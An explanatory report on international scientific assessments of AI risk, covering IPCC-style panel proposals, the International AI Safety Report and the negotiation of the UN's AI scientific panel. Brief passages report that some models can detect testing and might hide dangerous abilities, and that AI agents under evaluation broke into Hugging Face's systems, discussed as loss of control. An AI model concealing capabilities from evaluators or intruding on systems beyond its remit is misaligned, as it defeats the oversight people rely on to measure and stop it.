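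In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss what should follow that report. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded from the workshop that one body could not do everything. Including more governments slows a report, and covering more topics gives governments more to disagree about. Relying only on peer-reviewed papers excludes the newest evidence.

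They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one through a slow, broad process like the IPCC's, with governments involved in drafting. A separate group of independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and the UN could draw on its work.

| Design | Subject | Frequency | Who controls the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPAIS (Suleyman and colleagues) | AI safety and security | "Regularly" | Experts |
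| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Not specified | Experts, with approval by governments as an option |
| UN report (Pouget and colleagues) | A wide range of risks and benefits | Every few years | Scientists and governments together |
| Independent report (Pouget and colleagues) | Risks of advanced AI | At least yearly | Independent academics |

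Pouget and colleagues had more trouble finding a host for the independent report. The new national AI safety institutes had technical staff but came from a small group of friendly, mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had the best record of producing annual technical reports, but China was unlikely to join it as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but often raised money project by project. Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one report was possible, a UN-led scientific one would probably be the most viable.

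MIT Sloan published another proposal, also modeled on the IPCC, for a "global AI observatory". Everyone who used this model had to address how AI differs from the climate.

### How far AI moves during one assessment

An IPCC cycle takes about seven years. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises by roughly 4% in that time, so a climate report remains a reasonable guide until the next one is published.

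AI changes much faster. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, reported in July that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) described this as the doubling of "task complexity", but the finding is narrower. It comes from one study by METR, a non-profit evaluator, which measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it.

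Seven years between reports is 84 months, which would allow 12 doublings at the slow rate of one every seven months (84 ÷ 7) and 21 at the fast rate of one every four months (84 ÷ 4).

| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 years | 12 doublings, about 4,000-fold | 21 doublings, about 2 million-fold |
| 1 year | 1.7 doublings, about 3-fold | 3 doublings, 8-fold |
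| 6 months | 0.9 doublings, about 2-fold | 1.5 doublings, about 3-fold |

Suppose AI systems could do one-hour tasks when a report came out. Seven years later, at the slow rate, they could do tasks that take a person about two years of full-time work. At the fast rate, they could do tasks that would take a person about a thousand years, though it isn't clear what such a task would be. These figures illustrate the problem with a long reporting cycle and are not a forecast. The trend covers only a few years and one kind of work, and it could slow down or speed up. The seven-year figures are also unreliable because a three-month difference in the doubling time changes them by a factor of about 500.

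The obvious reply is to report more often. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its *Preliminary Report* page that it will publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, and shorter briefs on urgent topics as they arise. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested reports every six months, and extra ones when needed.

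An annual report cannot go through every stage that an IPCC report does. The climate panel's two main review rounds alone take at least 16 weeks, which would leave about eight months for drafting, two revisions, government comments and an approval session. Even a yearly report could be describing systems with a third to an eighth of the current ability, on this one measure, by the time the next one came out.

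Some questions take longer to answer, though. The UN Panel cites research finding that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect. Working out why the results differ could take years of employment records, so a slow review would suit that question better. This is a good argument for the two speeds that Pouget and colleagues proposed.

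### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Climate scientists get much of their data from government-funded satellites, ocean buoys and weather stations, and anyone can look up the papers that the IPCC cites. AI companies own most of the equivalent evidence. According to the UN Panel, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

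Suleyman and Schmidt thought that a trusted panel would encourage openness by giving companies somewhere to report and setting expectations about what they should share. If companies refused, the panel would compile whatever was public. The Hiroshima reporting scheme offers only mild support for their view, because the answers it receives are often general.

Pouget and colleagues suggested a trusted intermediary, such as a national safety institute. Companies would give it confidential test results and usage figures, and it would combine them and remove sensitive details before passing them to scientists. The panel could then report, for example, how many leading models had passed a certain level on a test of hacking ability without naming them. However, outsiders could not check the underlying data as they can check a published paper.

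Including companies' own experts on a panel would give it more knowledge but also more conflicts of interest. United Nations University (2025) advises panels to use private-sector insights only in ways that protect their integrity, which is difficult to arrange. Two of the seven people who proposed the IPAIS were running AI developers at the time. The proposal called for analysis free of "commercial bias", but it defined impartiality partly as respect for corporate intellectual property. A panel that depends on companies' goodwill for its data also has a reason to avoid offending them.

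Any panel that could only request information from developers would still face this problem. Legislatures could solve more of it by requiring developers to disclose test results, which would help even a panel without legal powers.

### A young science

Ho and colleagues noted that the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science drew on 14,000 papers, but they found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the commission would also lack a "robust" discipline that could resist political pressure. Climate scientists can point to decades of agreed measurements when a delegate proposes a false sentence.

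More people study AI risk now, but they still disagree about how to measure it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI system that millions of people use for different things. The EU's code of practice for such systems tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

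Even measuring what a model can do is difficult. The UN Panel lists several reasons:

- A model may have seen the answers to a public test during training.
- The best models get nearly everything right on many older tests, which therefore no longer distinguish between them.
- Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and might hide a dangerous ability.

Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Measuring a glacier does not change how fast it melts, so the climate panel does not face quite the same problem.

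Supporters of a panel can reply that an assessment is supposed to state uncertainty, as the IPCC did with its cautious finding of 1995. A panel could also help the field mature. Ho and colleagues proposed conferences, research agendas and a common conceptual framework, like the one the UN-backed biodiversity panel, IPBES, wrote to connect separate strands of research. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues for using one of the field's main conferences to train researchers in this work, because most of them have never tried to write down what their field agrees on.

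These are good reasons to start a panel early, but the comparison with 1995 is imperfect because climate scientists already had a long temperature record and a well-tested account of how greenhouse gases trap heat. An AI panel would start with less, so for some years its most useful findings may be about where experts disagree and what evidence would resolve their disagreements.

### No treaty waiting for the findings

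IPCC reports feed into climate negotiations that follow a timetable and include nearly every country. AI has no comparable process. The Framework Convention is not yet in force, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that many other initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Negotiators might therefore have no need for an AI panel's reports, even if the reports were excellent.

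But the IPCC was in the same position when it began, four years before governments agreed the UN climate convention. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), written for people planning a panel on drug-resistant infections, quotes the UN resolution that gave the IPCC its first tasks, which included suggesting elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". The early IPCC was therefore closer to policymaking than its present rule against prescribing policy would suggest.

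This answers most of the objection, but governments in 1988 were at least considering a convention, whereas several of today's leading AI powers prefer voluntary codes or national law. National legislators could still use a panel's findings without a treaty, since a parliament deciding which models need testing before release needs evidence as much as a treaty conference does.

### Commercial and military rivalry

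In *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued that an international panel would rely on good faith that other governments lack. She pointed out that the United States was racing China for AI supremacy and that the EU had fined American technology companies billions of dollars, and she doubted that China or the EU would judge American AI companies impartially.

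Rivalry between the United States and China is a serious obstacle. According to the UN Panel, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Both governments see AI as important to their armed forces. A country loses little by sharing its temperature records, but a detailed account of what its best AI models can do might help an adversary. Governments dealt with this at the UN by leaving military uses out of the panel's mandate, which made agreement easier but also excluded some of the most dangerous applications from the assessment.

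Melugin's conclusion goes further than her evidence. She warned against ceding influence to foreign governments, but a panel that only assesses research cannot fine a company or tell it what to build. Rival countries have also shared scientific bodies before. The UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, began in 1955 with the United States and the Soviet Union as members, while both were testing nuclear weapons. Pouget and colleagues are cautious about this precedent because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee does not address the economic benefits of nuclear technology. The UN Panel has American, Chinese and Russian members, who serve as individuals. They published a joint report in 2026, though presumably without access to information their governments wanted to keep secret.

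### Whether official consensus silences dissent

Melugin's colleague James Broughel made a different case in CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, writing that the IPCC's critics accuse it of exaggerating risks and playing down uncertainty and good news. They also say it encourages groupthink and lets governments fill author teams with like-minded scientists. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, he added that official statements from such bodies marginalise sceptics and put pressure on scientists to conform. He feared that this would hold back innovation in AI.

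Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite complaint, that the IPCC made its predictions of climate impacts too optimistic in order to reach political compromises. Both sets of critics could be right about different passages, but together their complaints make it hard to believe that consensus always pushes a report towards alarm. The direction probably depends on who takes part and what they want.

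Broughel also worried that an AI panel might eventually approve models before companies could sell them. The IPAIS proposal explicitly ruled out regulatory authority, although its use of the word "initially" gave his worry some basis. Melugin made the related argument that no small group can gather all the knowledge spread among engineers, users and entrepreneurs. This is a standard objection to central planning, and it has less force against a panel that summarises research and leaves the decisions to others.

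The worry about conformity is more substantial. A young field needs people who doubt its main assumptions, and an official summary can make them look like cranks. It can also understate real disagreement. The UN Panel published its first report as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in every detail. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objected that this approach obscured disputes the panel had a mandate to document.

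Panels can instead publish their disagreements. The interim report that Bengio's group published in May 2024 included a concern from Ireland's representative on the advisory panel that its tone was "excessively negative", which is roughly CEI's complaint. Publishing dissent does not help sceptics who were never invited to take part, so the choice of authors matters at least as much. A panel could publish its selection criteria and take nominations from outside governments.

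### What a different procedure could change

A panel could avoid some of these problems by not adopting the IPCC's procedure, which causes much of the delay and some of the pressure to obscure disagreement. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes one alternative. An advisory council would try to approve the annual report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough, so one or two governments could not hold it up. The council could add dissenting opinions in footnotes.

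Changing a panel's voting rules would not make companies release test results, stop models from detecting when they are being tested or persuade two armies to share information. Any panel would face these problems, including one run entirely by independent scientists. Any panel would also have some trouble keeping pace, because even a yearly report describes technology that has since changed. These problems limit what a panel could find out, but they are weak reasons not to have one, since governments working alone face the same gaps with fewer experts. The lack of a treaty is an even weaker objection, because it would affect how much governments use a report more than whether scientists can write it.

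Faster procedures also have drawbacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while too little can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. Under the Oxford rule, for instance, a government could disown a finding more easily than at the IPCC by quoting its own dissenting footnote in the next negotiation.

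## The International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

The British government commissioned a report while others were still proposing panels. It hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and on the second day the governments there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), these governments represented the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China.

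Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, as chair. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. His team would summarise existing research rather than do its own, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit. Britain would supply the secretariat. Governments had to agree only on one document with one chair and a deadline, which was a much smaller commitment than founding a panel with voting rules and a permanent budget.

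| Publication | Date | Experts | Occasion or subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | Paris summit |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | A smaller team | Capabilities and what they imply for risks |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | A smaller team | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | India's summit in New Delhi |

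The interim report took six months. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, explained that he had kept companies out of it to avoid conflicts of interest, but wanted their evidence for the full version. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu then reviewed the 2025 edition. OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026, when Zhipu was no longer listed. The report also marks with an asterisk any source published by an AI company, and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies, so readers can see how far a finding depends on the industry.

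The team finished writing the first full report on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above earlier results on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note to *International AI Safety Report* telling readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since his colleagues wrote their risk assessments. His longer-term response was to publish Key Updates. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field was moving too quickly for "a single yearly publication". The second, on safeguards, followed a month later (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

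### Who decides what it says

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as chair, decides the scope, appoints the writers and has the final say on the wording. The UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired its principles for the report. Some of these, including neutrality on policy, match the IPCC's, but the IPCC gives no individual this much control.

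A team of more than 30 wrote the second edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts on their subjects. A combined draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporated the comments "where appropriate".

Governments take part through the advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. The nominees include researchers, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office. They give "technical feedback only". A nominee can ask Bengio to change a sentence. If he refuses, the 2024 rules allow the nominee to record a differing view in a footnote or appendix.

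Publicity for the report has sometimes overstated the governments' role. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Montréal, described all 96 experts as nominees of governments and international bodies, but only the 33 on the advisory panel were.

Jackson and colleagues thought it would be hard to protect an IPCC-like body for AI risk from commercial and geopolitical pressure without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. Bengio's arrangement gives more weight to protection. It has no approval session like the IPCC's, and no government can veto a finding. But because governments have not agreed to the findings, ministers can disown them more easily than those in an IPCC summary.

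### How the writers handle disagreement

The 2024 rules require the writers to state clearly where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition hold very different views. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that people should think of it as a fairly normal technology.

In the passage on jobs, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the ones that AI replaces, while others argue that widespread automation could substantially reduce employment and wages. The early evidence they cite cannot yet settle the disagreement. It showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

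The summary does not give the number of economists in each camp or the writers' confidence in either view. IPCC authors would have to rate their confidence in a finding like this. Bengio's team writes that AI will "likely" automate many cognitive tasks, but uses the word in its ordinary sense, whereas the IPCC uses it for a probability of at least 66%. That is reasonable where few comparable studies exist, but it makes it harder to tell whether the evidence has become stronger between editions or the writers have only changed their phrasing.

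Nominees have made little visible use of their right to dissent. Both entries in the interim report's "Differing views" section came from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. Besides his complaint about the negative tone, he asked for more on AI's effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments "a significant omission". Neither full edition has such a section. The nominees may have been satisfied, or they may have decided that a note at the back was not worth writing.

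### Why it covers only general-purpose AI

Governments at Bletchley asked for a report on frontier AI. Bengio's team widened the scope slightly to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot that writes both letters and software. The team chose general-purpose AI because it had advanced especially fast and researchers had studied its risks less. This scope excludes a program that only plays chess. It also excludes an algorithm that a welfare office uses only to score claims, even though such an algorithm might already be harming people.

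The boundary between general-purpose AI and other AI is not entirely clear-cut, as Bengio admitted in 2024. The 2026 edition counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several other tasks.

The International AI Safety Report covers the benefits of AI in much less depth than the risks. It notes that AI is useful in medicine, education and research, but does not try to assess those gains fully. A government deciding whether to allow a product would need to weigh both, so it would have to look elsewhere for evidence of the benefits.

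The list of risks grew and then shrank. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the concentration of the market in a few companies, and the gap between countries in AI research. The 2026 edition dropped these sections and focused on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. It still covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and jobs, and added a section on whether relying on AI weakens people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

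Bengio said the scope was cut because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because the UN Panel would be looking at the broader effects. The narrower scope is also closer to what governments had asked for in 2023, but it did not suit everyone. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government that hosted the 2026 summit, wrote in his foreword that fair access to computing power and data was essential for India and other developing countries. The sections the writers removed included the one on the research gap, which dealt most directly with that concern.

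### Forecasts and scenarios

The main change of method in 2026 was to describe possible futures more specifically. The interim report had said little more than that experts disagreed about the pace of progress and that a wide range of outcomes was possible. The second edition included predictions of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD. The scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research.

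Officials can use a scenario to test a policy. For instance, they could ask whether a rule that relies on months of safety testing before release would still work if developers produced much better models every few weeks. The scenarios and forecasts stretch the original mandate, since governments at Bletchley had asked for a summary of existing research rather than new material. Including them is probably worthwhile, because published studies in this field often describe models that developers have already replaced.

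The scenarios also help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they understand a risk may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The International AI Safety Report cannot resolve this dilemma and does not recommend a choice, but it lists the gaps in the evidence on each risk so that governments know what they would be waiting for.

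### What governments have done with it

The first full report came out less than two weeks before the February 2025 summit in Paris, where governments were supposed to use it. By then many of them had lost interest in AI safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a leaked draft of the summit statement as containing "only the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims". The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". The United States did not sign the final statement. Neither did Britain, the report's main sponsor, partly because it thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

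Governments have done more to circulate the report at home. Advisory panel members are supposed to promote its findings in their countries, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page summarises the second edition for the public and names the Australian nominee, Liming Zhu, and four Australian organisations that contributed. DFKI, the research centre that Germany's nominee runs, announced the edition in *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026).

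These modest uses involve governments telling people about the report, not changing rules because of it. A rule change caused by the report would be hard to identify anyway, since it contains no recommendations for a parliament to adopt or reject. The report may help most in ministries with few AI specialists, which could not produce such a survey themselves and would otherwise depend more on what companies told them.

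### The United States drops out

The American nominee in January 2025 was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. In July the British list named Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The October Key Update still included 30 countries, but the United States was absent from the February 2026 edition, which included 29.

Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. It may have disliked the contents, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international commitments, since the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

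The text itself probably lost little. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write it, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. Bengio could also publish on schedule because the report did not need an approval session. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reports on a seminar about the new edition at a Washington think tank a week after it came out, so people in American policy circles were still reading it.

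Bengio replied that the report did not depend on American support, though broader agreement would be better. That is fair for the science. But most of the leading developers are American, and the US government, which has the most power to make them disclose test results, no longer backs the report.

### One host and no standing mandate

Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five were at Mila. The British Crown owns the copyright. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), the university called the first edition a "U.K. government report". That description was wrong about who controlled the text, but the mistake is understandable, and governments that distrust Britain might make it too.

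Bengio answers that he made independence a condition. In both the interim and first full reports, he wrote that it was important to him that Britain had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". According to each edition, the experts had full discretion over its content. There is no sign that British officials have used their position to change a finding.

The report's dependence on British money and staff is a harder criticism to answer. The 2024 rules applied only to the first report and required the secretariat to "explore options" for continuing after that year. No treaty or UN resolution obliges anyone to pay for another edition. British support has, however, continued through a change of government. The Conservative government that commissioned the report lost office in July 2024, and its Labour successor supported both full editions.

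### Sharing a chair with the UN Panel

Since 2026 Bengio has also co-chaired the UN Panel. In principle, the two bodies divide the work. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the UN Panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. The safety report examines a few frontier risks in more depth. This division is fairly close to the two-report plan that Pouget and colleagues recommended.

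Ideas also pass between the safety report and the UN Panel. In July 2026, the Panel warned that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on, which is half of the report's evidence dilemma. Researchers already group the two together, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both in a single footnote.

But the division has not held very well. The UN Panel chose loss of control, one of the safety report's central subjects, for its first thematic brief in September 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Bengio said in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system. Seven months earlier, he and his colleagues had written in the safety report that current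 systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks.

The two statements define loss of control differently, which makes them easier to reconcile than they look. In the safety report, the term means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The UN brief sets a lower threshold, using the term when people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. An official who read only the two summaries could easily miss the difference and conclude that the scientists had reversed themselves.

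Sharing a chair should make it easier for the two bodies to agree on definitions and avoid duplicate work. It also makes them less useful as a check on each other. The UN Panel has 39 other members and the safety report has its own writers, but if both conclude that a risk is serious, a sceptical government could reasonably question how independent those conclusions were.

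## How the United Nations panel was negotiated and designed, 2024 to 2026

The UN Panel began as a proposal from a temporary advisory group that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened in 2023. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the group's final report a year later, recommended a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every government could discuss how to govern the technology, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. On 22 September 2024, governments included both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement within the wider Pact for the Future. They left almost everything else to a second round of talks in New York, including who would choose the experts and whether governments would have any say in what the experts wrote.

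Costa Rica and Spain led those talks. In February 2025 they published a list of ideas from the first consultations, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It described a more active panel than the one that exists today, one that would issue early warnings and start its own research on "capacity-building gaps", meaning the skills and equipment that poorer countries lack. The final resolution includes neither task and limits the panel to assessing existing research, as the IPCC does.

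### Five drafts in four months

The first full draft appeared on 19 March 2025. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a panel with two committees. Guterres would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. All 60 would serve as individuals.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the small expert committee because it could move quickly. Civil society groups were more worried that companies or states might capture it. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), they asked for safeguards against both and complained that the roles of the two committees were unclear.

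Researchers working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative wanted governments to be part of the panel. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested replacing the 40 advisers with a council of 40 states, which would approve both the list of experts and the final report. Governments would then be more likely to find the report politically relevant. The experts could not be current employees of a government or a company. The researchers cited the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the 36-state council of the International Civil Aviation Organization as precedents. The comparison is a little awkward because those agencies set standards, while the panel would only describe evidence.

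The UN came closest to copying the IPCC in Costa Rica and Spain's second draft, on 15 May. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it included a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly. Governments would have met there twice a year to hear about the panel's progress and give it their views. They would also have elected half of a 20-person committee to pick the panel's members, with Guterres appointing the other half. But even this Plenary would not have approved the panel's reports.

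Three weeks later the Plenary and the committee were both gone, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records. From then on, the drafts kept changing on a narrower point, which was how far governments could influence the choice of members:

- **4 June:** Guterres would propose 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint, with "due consideration" for candidates whom governments nominated. This version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.
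- **24 June:** The next United Nations draft kept government nominations, made disclosure compulsory and allowed no more than two members of one nationality.
- **17 July:** Government nominations and the nationality limit both disappeared from the United Nations text. A limit of two members from one institution took their place.
- **26 August:** The General Assembly adopted a version with government nominations, both limits and compulsory disclosure.

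### What the two sides wanted

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, later described the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel of influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the drafts are consistent with his account.

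Developing countries had a reason to want governments to nominate panel members. Africa produces only about 2% of the world's AI research, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), which summarises a meeting of diplomats and experts. A UN official looking for famous names could easily overlook African researchers, while a ministry in Nairobi would know whom to suggest. But governments could also nominate people who would follow their instructions, and if enough did, the panel would not be independent in practice.

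Neither side wanted technology companies, which pay for much of the research on AI, to steer the panel. Oweke adds that governments also wanted to protect it from the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Several agencies had lobbied for wording that would strengthen their own position.

Governments settled the argument about their own role largely by leaving provisions out of the resolution. They kept the right to nominate members, the General Assembly's power to appoint them, and up to two meetings a year at which they could give the co-chairs their views. They gave up the Plenary and gained no right to see drafts or approve the text. They also adopted no rules on how the panel should select evidence, review its work or resolve disagreements. Oweke, who was present, calls the resolution vague and attributes this to "political expediency".

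The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN library's entry for *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United States did not request a vote, although its delegate requested one that same morning on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, warned other countries not to mistake the bloc's "considerable flexibility" for a retreat from its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence.

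### What resolution 79/325 set up

The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the discussion forum in a four-page resolution. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. UN staff cannot join, but people who work for companies or governments can. Members must keep their disclosures of interests up to date, but the resolution sets no rule for when a conflict of interest should keep someone out of a discussion.

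The members elect two co-chairs, only one of whom may come from a developed country, since the other has to represent the developing world. They can also choose as many as three vice-chairs. The panel must produce an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase that closely follows the IPCC's description of its own work.

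The panel can also write thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary, which lets it respond to something new without waiting for the next annual report. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny in exchange for speed, though the resolution sets no standard of review for the annual report either. Demand for briefs is already high. At a General Assembly meeting in June 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the EU asked for briefs on nine subjects, from cybersecurity to education.

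Funding is a weak point in the panel's design. The General Assembly told Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources", so it got no new budget. Anyone, including companies, may contribute voluntarily as long as the UN makes the contributions public. An AI developer could therefore help pay for the panel that assesses its products. It is surprising that governments accepted this after the concern about corporate influence, but they had not offered to pay for the panel themselves.

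Panel members are unpaid, as are IPCC authors. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the lack of pay may make it hard to involve experts from poorer countries, whose institutions are already short of resources. The work can also take considerable time. Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly that most panel members were attending two or three meetings a week, and he asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings.

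The March draft named the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat. Governments removed the names in June and asked for support from across the UN system, but all three bodies ended up involved. According to the United Nations, the digital office now coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The secretariat provides the support the panel requests and does not direct the science, and no UN official reviews or approves the findings.

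The General Assembly could still change any of these arrangements when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

### From 2,600 candidates to a contested vote

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each of the 40 places. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the digital office reviewed the applications. In early February 2026 he recommended 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups. Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair, counted 33 countries among them.

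On 12 February the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, a press summary of the meeting, reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

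The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the discussion forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, she also said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the selection lacked transparency.

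The panel can only describe evidence, so the complaint about regulation does not apply to it. The complaint applies slightly better to the forum, where governments are supposed to look for common ground on policy that can later turn into rules. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because the UN published its criteria and the 40 names but explains only in general terms how the reviewers chose them from 2,600 candidates.

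Supporters did not answer the American points one by one. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. The Group of 77 (2026) also said it had always wanted transparent selection based on merit. Spain came closest to a direct reply on sovereignty, arguing that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that "no State" can govern alone. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, called on members to protect the panel's independence.

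Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who it said helped to manage a large state-owned bank. The General Assembly voted on the list of 40 as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and abstained. Richer countries had feared this kind of case when they argued against government nominations.

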